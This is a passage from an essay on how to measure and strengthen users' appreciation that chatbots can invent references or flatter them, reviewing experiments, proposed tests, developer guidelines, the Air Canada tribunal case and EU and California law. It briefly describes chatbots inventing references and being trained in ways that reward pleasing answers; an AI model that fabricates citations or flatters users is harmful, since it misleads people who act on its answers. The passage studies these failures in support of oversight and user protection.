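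The score for a single user is also imprecise. With ten tasks in each mode, Ben's score of 50 points has a standard error of about 19, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12 to 88. Forty tasks in each mode would halve the standard error, but few users would complete 80 tasks. The short version is therefore better for comparing groups, such as people who saw different versions of a disclosure.

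An alternative score comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they respond at all. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to accepting right and wrong advice. Its usual measure, d′, converts each rate to a position on the normal curve before subtracting. Ben's d′ is about 1.37, while Ana's and Carla's are both 0. Someone who already checks 85% of the time has little room to check more, and the conversion allows for this. But without an adjustment, d′ has no finite value for rates of 0% or 100%, which were common in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. The simple difference is also easier to explain to users.

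### Separating reasoned choices

Ana might believe that any reference could be invented but think that checking isn't worth the trouble. The researchers can test this by varying how much an error costs her. Suppose that pressing the button costs 5 cents and always shows whether a reference is invented, and that using an invented reference costs her 20 cents in some tasks and $2 in others.

| Task | Chance of an invented reference | Loss if she uses it | Expected gain from checking | Worth 5 cents? |
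|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mode, high stakes | 10% | $2 | 20 cents | Yes |
| Ordinary mode, low stakes | 10% | 20 cents | 2 cents | No |
| Catalogue mode, high stakes | 0% | $2 | 0 | No |
| Catalogue mode, low stakes | 0% | 20 cents | 0 | No |

A user who appreciates the limit and weighs whether checking is worth the effort will check only in ordinary mode with $2 at stake. If Ana starts checking under those conditions, her earlier choice not to check was reasoned. If she still checks nothing, she may think her references are safe. A generally distrustful user will check whenever $2 is at stake, in either mode. The researchers should therefore calculate the score from the high-stakes tasks alone, since low-stakes tasks would lower the scores of people who are behaving sensibly.

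Researchers can also vary the price of a check. At 30 cents, no check in the table is worth making. A user who still pays for checks at that price is probably checking out of habit, or dislikes being wrong more than losing money.

People say that stakes affect whether they check an AI system's output. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified the output and 51% said they did so selectively. One said she was more likely to check when a wrong answer would matter more and when she knew less about the subject. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of survey respondents said high stakes prompted them to double-check. These are also self-reports, and the proposed test would show whether the same people behave this way.

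Payments of up to $2 are a weak substitute for the risk to a lawyer's reputation, and the test works only for limits that cause errors users can practically check. It couldn't easily measure appreciation of sycophancy, because a user can't look up whether she treated a friend badly. Researchers could instead record whether she asks for the friend's side of the story or consults another person. They would also need comparison tasks in which flattery could do no harm, such as converting units.

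### How it compares with existing measures

| Measure | What it records | Why it cannot isolate appreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | How far the user says she trusts the system | High trust may be justified, and a distrustful user may rely on the system anyway |
| AI literacy scale | Self-rated or tested knowledge and skill | It covers understanding at most |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Whether her decision follows a wrong answer | She may have checked and missed the error |
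| Offloading Score | How much of the work AI saves her | She can delegate a lot and still believe the limit applies |
| Log of opened sources | How often she consults other pages | She may check everything out of habit |

Self-rated literacy can't be used to measure even understanding. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's self-ratings with their test scores, and found a correlation of only 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme, so other scales might show a stronger correlation.

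Researchers have refined the measurement of accepted wrong answers by asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two such measures: relative AI reliance, which is whether a person who starts out wrong switches to correct advice, and relative self-reliance, which is whether a person who starts out right resists wrong advice. Like Bo and colleagues' figures, both leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. Both also require the person to have an initial answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for references usually doesn't have one, and an invented reference is most dangerous in that situation.

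*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim et al., 2026) measures how much work a user hands over to AI. Software records the user's screen, mouse and keyboard, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. For every step that involved AI, the model estimates the steps an average person would have taken without it. If the user took *n* steps and the estimated version without AI has *m* steps, the score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*. For example, a user who took 60 steps to do a task estimated to take 100 without AI would score 0.40.

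To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference. The one-hour group also had a higher share of code from AI, 15% against 5%, but that difference was not significant.

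Developers can have a high Offloading Score without overrelying on AI, as Padmakumar and colleagues recognize. Eleven developers had moderate to high scores and still understood their code well. Five of them said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build themselves.

The score also changes little when users check the AI's work. If the user with 60 steps took another ten to check the work by hand, the formula would add those ten steps to both versions. Her score would be (110 − 70)/110, or 0.36, only slightly lower than before.

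Logs of which sources users open are the most useful starting point because they directly show whether users check answers. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on measuring overreliance, recommend tracking whether people verify answers in controlled studies with planted errors. In a similar experiment, described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared AI answers, four right and four wrong, and recorded whether they searched the web or opened the links provided. Participants consulted outside sources less when the interface displayed the model's uncertainty about each step of its reasoning. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking, but this can't be confirmed from logs alone.

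Comparing how often users check right and wrong answers can show whether something about a wrong answer makes them suspicious, but this isn't the same as appreciating the AI's limits. A good fake reference looks just like a real one, so a user who appreciates that an AI can invent references will check both equally often. The proposed test instead compares how often users check answers when the error can occur and when it can't. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that had varied the kind of content in this way, although researchers often assume that people are more careful with content they know to be error-prone.

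### What validation would require

Researchers would first have to check that raters agree, by having two of them mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks. The raters would most likely disagree about whether a reason is good enough, such as "it's from a journal I know". One rater may also be consistently stricter than another, and Peh and colleagues describe a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity. They would treat an automated rater like any other, so researchers would have to show that it agrees with other raters and is fair.

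A test of appreciation must also measure something that a test of understanding doesn't. The two scores may correlate, since nobody can apply a fact she hasn't grasped, but some people with full marks for understanding should do badly on appreciation. If almost nobody did, the extra questions would be pointless, and the theory that informed users lack appreciation would be doubtful too.

The hardest requirement for a measure of appreciation is that it predict later behaviour. A few weeks after the interview, researchers would observe the same people using a chatbot for work that seemed unrelated to the test. People with higher appreciation scores should check more of the references that might be invented, even after researchers control for understanding, trust and a general habit of checking. But people who understand their situation better don't always choose differently. In Christopher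 and colleagues' trial of a video about research methods, for example, misconception scores were not associated with willingness to take part in research.

Another test is whether people with relevant experience score higher. In the 1999 study of women with depression, all six who had taken part in research before got full marks for appreciation, while on two of the three questions only about half of the other 20 did. Similarly, people who have been harmed by an invented reference should do better than people who have only read about one, though the lawyers who repeated the mistake are a reason not to expect a large difference.

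Researchers should also ask some users to explain their answers at length. To validate the student reliance scale, its developers interviewed 14 students with high, medium and low scores and compared how the students described their behaviour with what their scores implied. Similar interviews could show whether a user who answered "one in ten" believed the figure applied to her own reference or was only repeating what the interviewer had told her.

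The behavioural score has to be reliable, meaning that users would get similar scores if they took the test again with different tasks. Peh and colleagues stress that results on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks a person gets. They give a standard formula for the benefit of lengthening a test, in which a test with reliability ρ has a reliability of *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) when it is made *k* times as long. A test with a reliability of 0.5 would reach 0.8 if it were four times as long, provided the added tasks were equivalent to the old ones.

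Another weakness of the written form is that a chatbot could fill it in. Peh and colleagues define an item's "AI floor" as the success rate of the easiest way to get AI to do the work. If the floor is *c* and a user's chance of success is *P*, the item gives only 1 − *c*/*P* of the information it otherwise would about that user. With a floor of 25% and a 50% chance of success, half of the information is lost. On a question as simple as what can go wrong with references, the floor would be close to 100%, so users would have to answer without AI. Researchers would also need to repeat this work whenever the model changed, because its weaknesses and its ability to answer the questions would change too.

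Even a test that met all these requirements would lack a gold standard, as tests of appreciation in medicine do. Researchers can at least compare the interview with the behavioural score. If a user gave excellent interview answers but scored zero on behaviour, she might have forgotten the limit while working. The researchers could remind her of it halfway through the tasks and see whether her behaviour changed.

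### Objections to testing users

Interview questions about the limit may remind users of it and change how they do the tasks. Users should therefore do the tasks before the interview, and a random subset could do the interview first to show how large the effect is. Being watched may also make users check more. Yazan and colleagues' participants had installed a tracker, and every question came with a web search button, so they probably checked more than they would at home. The difference score should be less sensitive to this than a simple count, because being watched ought to raise checking in both modes.

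One objection to planting errors is that it deceives people. Researchers can avoid outright lies by disclosing the true rate of invented references, and they should correct every invented reference before the user leaves. They can also use mistakes that a chatbot really made. Yazan and colleagues sampled their chatbot's answers until they had a right one and a wrong one, then made only minor edits. These precautions would not justify planting errors in people's real work. If a company added invented references to live answers to see who noticed, one could end up in a court filing or a patient's notes. In a deployed system, the test should be run in a practice session that users have chosen to join.

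The privacy risk depends on how much the researchers record. Calculating the Offloading Score requires screenshots and a record of every keystroke and click, which could capture passwords and private messages. Yazan and colleagues' extension recorded only which page was open, stopped when the experiment ended, and let participants see and delete individual addresses. The proposed test could collect even less, because it requires only the mode and whether the user pressed the button. The software could calculate both percentages on the user's device and send only those. The test would miss checks made on a phone or in a book, so some careful users would appear not to check.

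The objection with the most at stake is that employers and developers might use the scores against users. The law generally presumes that adults can make their own decisions, but an employer could use a low score to deny someone access to a useful tool. If a user were harmed, a developer could try to shift responsibility to her, using a low score to argue that she was careless or a high score to argue that she knew the risk and accepted it.

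The test's imprecision is a good reason to forbid such uses. Ben's interval of 12 to 88 points is far too wide to support any decision about him. But if a thousand users have full marks for understanding and an average score near zero, that is evidence about the disclosure they all read, and the developer can be asked to improve it. Professions with a duty to check are a partial exception, since a bar association may fairly expect lawyers to prove that they can use AI safely. But a court can check whether a lawyer has verified his citations without measuring what he believes, by ordering him to file copies of the cases from a legal database.

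## How appreciation could be supported in use

A court can require a lawyer to file copies of the cases he cites, but most people use AI systems unsupervised. The best evidence that people can be helped to recognize that a limit applies to them comes from clinical trials.

### Explaining the reasons behind a trial

Christopher and colleagues tested their video on 154 patients with cancer, heart disease, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression. Each patient learned about an imaginary trial for his or her own illness from a narrated slideshow that imitated an ordinary consent form. Before that, 74 of them, chosen at random, watched a 12-minute explanation of why trials work as they do. This "scientific reframing" covered five areas:

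- Purpose: the researchers are comparing treatments because they genuinely don't know which is better.
- Randomisation: chance assigns the treatments, to keep the comparison fair, and the researchers can't influence it.
- Restrictions: limits on doses and on other medicines keep the results valid.
- Blinding: patients and doctors don't know who is getting which drug, so their expectations can't distort the results.
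- Whose benefit: all these rules exist to improve the science, not the care of the people in the trial.

On the ten-item scale, patients who saw the reframing had an average misconception score of 24.9, compared with 30.9 for the others. Each patient answered only once, so this is a difference between two groups, not a fall over time. The paper's abstract gives 26.4 instead of 24.9, without explanation, which would reduce the gap from 6 points to 4.5, below the researchers' five-point threshold. The table and the discussion both use the 6-point gap, so 26.4 is probably the mistake. The reframing group also included more college graduates, who tend to have fewer misconceptions, but the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for education.

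About 52% of the reframing group said they would join the trial, compared with 56% of the others. The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out anything from a 20-point drop to a 12-point rise. More tellingly, misconception scores were almost identical among willing (27.9) and unwilling (27.8) patients. A patient can accept that chance will pick her drug and still want to take part, perhaps to help future patients. Correcting a belief need not change a choice, so judging the video by how many people it put off would have led to the wrong conclusion that it was useless.

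### A similar explanation for AI users

No published study appears to have tested an equivalent for chatbot users. It might be a short video they watch before first using a chatbot. The patients mistook a trial for a continuation of their care, and some users may similarly mistake a chatbot for an expert who has looked into their case. The right-hand column below is a proposal.

| What the trial video explains | What a chatbot video could explain (untested) |
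|---|---|
| The researchers don't know which treatment is better | The developer doesn't know which of today's answers are wrong |
| Chance assigns your treatment | Nobody reviews your answer before you read it |
| The protocol stops doctors from tailoring your care | The chatbot may lack facts that matter, such as your medical history or the other side of your quarrel |
| You can't tell which drug you have been taking | You can't tell a false answer by its style, because the same process writes the true ones |
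| The rules serve the science, not your care | Training can reward answers that please people, so the chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that you are right |

The parallel is loose because researchers choose randomisation and blinding for good reasons that the trial video can explain, whereas a chatbot's errors are faults that its developer would rather remove. Some evidence also goes against the idea. Puppart and Aru's text about how ChatGPT works and fails mostly made students reject more of its correct solutions. A fair test would compare the video with a plain list of the same limits and measure whether viewers did more of their checking where those limits apply.

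### Pointing to the weak spots

Developers can often give a more specific warning than "this system can make mistakes". If they know that it does badly on a particular kind of question, they could say so whenever such a question comes up. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people. Participants sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, satellite images into types of terrain, or photographs of birds into species. One group worked alone, and a second saw labels from a simulated AI system that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group saw the same labels, along with a note on the 10 of 30 items where the system was weakest, giving its accuracy on items of that type.

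People who saw the notes did better than people who worked alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite image task. A fairer comparison is with people who had the AI system but no notes, and there the only significant advantage was on two species of woodpecker. People working alone could tell the woodpeckers apart, but people with the AI system lost accuracy by following its mistakes, and the notes reversed that loss. Blanchard and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they credit the notes with improvements in all three tasks.

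The fake reviews show how a precise warning can fail. The AI system was right about only 20% of the reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and the notes gave that figure. Every review was either real or fake, so a participant who reversed the system's label on these reviews would have been right 80% of the time. Yet the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on them. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the system even when they knew it was probably wrong. If so, they had a fact about the answer in front of them but didn't see what followed from it, and seeing that is part of appreciation. But each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

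That work predates the wide use of chatbots, and later results are mixed. Orchinik and Rand found that telling people which side a chatbot would argue protected them hardly better than a general warning. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) had more success with confidence scores. In that study, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI system that gave a confidence score with each recommendation. Scores that matched how often the system was right improved people's accuracy by 20%, but misleading scores improved it by only 2%. With misleading scores, people tended to accept wrong recommendations that came with high confidence.

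Developers can have a system express uncertainty in words as well as numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, a 2024 experiment with 404 people answering medical questions. Answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but" led people to agree with the system less and get more questions right. The more impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Neither phrase eliminated overreliance.

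An AI system can also decline to answer where it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's acceptance of the advice it does give. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before they saw the AI system's advice. For about half of them, the system always gave advice. The others read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers then compared how often people in each group switched to the system's recommendation in the last two decisions.

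| How participants rated their own financial skill | System always advised | System sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts became more receptive to the advice, apparently because evaluating every recommendation had tired them. The small drop among the others was not significant. These results don't show whether abstention reduces overreliance, because the advice was always sound. If abstaining on hard questions makes some users readier to accept the remaining answers, they may also accept more wrong ones. Users could also assume an answer is safe because the system chose to give it.

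### Making people think before they accept

A person who has already reached her own answer can compare it with the AI system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can accept a suggestion automatically. In the first, people decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their decision. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, tried to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table gives the results for meals where the system was wrong.

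| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the wrong ingredient, as the AI suggested | 64% | 48% | – |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion on both choices | 30% | 26% | – |
| Got both choices right | 3% | 9% | 18% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance in choosing the ingredient, but not in the full decision. Even with forcing, people did much worse on meals where the AI system's advice was misleading than people who had no AI system. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

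Across all the meals, including those where the system's suggestion was right, people did about equally well with and without forcing, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. Based on the averages, when the system was right, people removed the right ingredient roughly 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop the feature. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

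Later studies give little reason to think that deciding first is enough. In studies by Bo and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, all participants decided first, and many still switched to false answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would be violent.

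Interrupting people to make them think may matter less than what they are made to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan. Others had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to choosing between the exercises.

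Teachers can train the same habit in advance. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. It covered how language models write and why they fail, and pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a useful answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half the prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

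| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who attended were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Unlike the students in Puppart and Aru's experiment, who only read about ChatGPT's faults, they do not seem to have become suspicious of everything, since they accepted good prompts about as often as the pupils who did not attend. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop made pupils more likely to act on the problems they noticed. A course on appreciation would have a similar aim, and the practice may have made the difference.

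The comparison between the two studies is only suggestive, because they measured different behaviour. Clerc and colleagues did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources or test whether they did. They assigned pupils to groups by whole class, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows whether the habits lasted longer than two days.

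### Making a check easier

Users who accept that an answer may be wrong still have to check it, and they are more likely to do so if checking takes one click. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer included an explanation and whether it included links to sources, most of which were accurate and relevant.

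| Agreed with Theta when it was | No links or explanation | Links only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Links on their own improved both figures, which few of the other measures did. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so the last two columns are closest to everyday use. In those columns, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only 6 points.

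Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even after opening a source, they still got the question wrong almost two-thirds of the time.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) removed most of the remaining effort by putting the evidence in the same window. Their 208 participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research, and could open two source documents with a click. They overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the system was right or wrong. People who trusted the system less relied on the evidence more. However, the researchers had hidden where the documents came from and chosen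 them to be relevant. A chatbot that selects its own evidence may select passages that support its mistake.

### What an assistant could do in conversation

A chatbot can respond to what a particular user is doing, which a banner or a video can't. It could use three steps from a good consent interview, though nobody seems to have tested them together.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give before moving out, and it answers 30 days. It could first tell her that the number of days is the part most likely to be wrong, because it hasn't seen her lease and the rules differ from place to place. It could then ask how she will use the answer. If she is only curious, the conversation can end there. If she is about to send her landlord a letter, it could ask her to say, in her own words, what she needs to check first. "The notice period, in my lease" would show that she has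 connected the chatbot's limit with her own situation. If her answer is vaguer, such as "I'll make sure it's all correct," the chatbot could ask which part she means.

Each step could go wrong. Naming a limit helps only if the chatbot picks the right one, as the misleading confidence scores showed. A user may also assume that everything it didn't mention is safe. The chatbot would also be marking her reply, so a wrong idea about what needs checking could go uncorrected. If she got into the habit of typing answers she knew the chatbot would accept, the last step would test only her memory.

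The question about use carries a less obvious risk. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before answering. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a stated requirement. For example, a chatbot might ask whether a customer wants to fit a new lock herself and respect her preference, but recommend an option that misses her deadline. People were more likely to accept a mistake about something the chatbot had asked about than a mistake about something it hadn't.

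Being asked a question seems to have reassured people that somebody had taken care of the details, and the tenant might feel the same. A designer could try having the chatbot wait until it has answered to ask how she plans to use the answer, then immediately ask her what needs checking. The exchange would then end with her task rather than the chatbot's apparent attentiveness. We don't know whether this would prevent the false reassurance.

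Users would also find these steps maddening after every answer. Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting notes to failures that are common or serious. The rule for when checking is worthwhile implies that a chatbot should intervene when an error is fairly likely, would have serious consequences and can be detected. The notice period example meets all three conditions, which a recipe suggestion rarely would.

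### What developers tell their models about reliance

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are more specific about errors. They say the model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and should take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. This resembles the first step in the tenant's conversation and ties the warning to the user's decision, as a consent assessor would.

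In those versions, neither set of guidelines instructs the model to check whether the user has taken in the warning. Both describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may behave differently. Anthropic's test of reliance is hard to apply because a model would have to predict what a user would think on reflection, and a user who doesn't appreciate a limit may endorse reliance that she would regret if she appreciated it.

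### Who should carry the burden

All of these measures require effort from the user, and there is a good case that the developer should do the work instead. A developer can test a system on thousands of questions and see how often it fails, while a user sees only the answers she receives. A correction by the developer also protects all users at once, including those who would never read a warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways companies can catch errors before they reach a user: making the system draw on documents the company has verified, and having a person review some answers.

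Companies also help create the trust that their disclaimers are meant to temper. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation posting the warning usually advertises the product too. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal placed the burden of a chatbot's error on the airline rather than the customer. In 2022, a traveller whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's policy ruled out claims after the trip, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page explaining this. When the airline refused to pay, the traveller took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which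 in 2024 awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct information was available on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, so the airline could not make the customer responsible for checking by supplying a link. The result seems right, since the airline could have compared its chatbot's answers with its policy far more easily than any traveller could.

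Some errors will remain however hard developers work, and somebody has to catch them. Better models also don't automatically lead to better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of 1,298 members of the public who used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Those models are now old, but the gap still shows that a good model can't help much if people leave out important symptoms or misread its answer.

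Users also know things that no developer can. Air Canada could have checked its fare policy, but the maker of a general chatbot can't read a tenant's lease unless she provides it, and doesn't know whether she is about to act on the answer. A sensible division would make companies responsible for facts they control or can test, and users responsible for checking facts about their own situation. Professionals such as lawyers would keep their existing duty to check both. Companies would still have to tell users clearly which facts to check themselves, and small print saying that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't do that.

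### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to inform people or train staff. Three provisions of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, come closest to the subject:

- Literacy (Article 4): companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to give their staff, and others operating the systems on their behalf, a sufficient level of AI literacy. The duty doesn't extend to customers.
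- Oversight (Article 14): providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, and override it.
- Disclosure (Article 50): people who interact with an AI system must be able to know that it is one, unless this is obvious, and providers must mark AI-generated content so that it can be identified.

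In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing companies' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The 2024 wording may therefore not reflect what companies must do today.

Article 14 comes closest of the three to addressing appreciation, because it concerns people's awareness of their own tendency to over-rely on AI. But it covers only high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and the people assigned to oversee them. It requires that these overseers be enabled to stay aware of the tendency, which a provider could try to do with good instructions and a suitable interface. It doesn't require anyone to check whether an overseer believes the output on her screen could be wrong.

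California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. As signed, it requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human
- maintain a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continued use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
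- disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

People harmed by a violation can sue. The protocol and the breaks may protect users whatever they believe. The notice that a chatbot is artificial, however, closely resembles the basic banner that had no detectable effect on anything Ibrahim and colleagues measured in their experiment.

Neither law, in these versions, requires users to appreciate an AI system's limits. Such a requirement would be hard to justify because it would mean testing adults before they could use an ordinary product. A legislature could more reasonably require a company to show, with a sample of volunteers, that people who read its warning check more of the answers the warning covers. If the warning failed this test, the company would have to improve it or fix the underlying fault.
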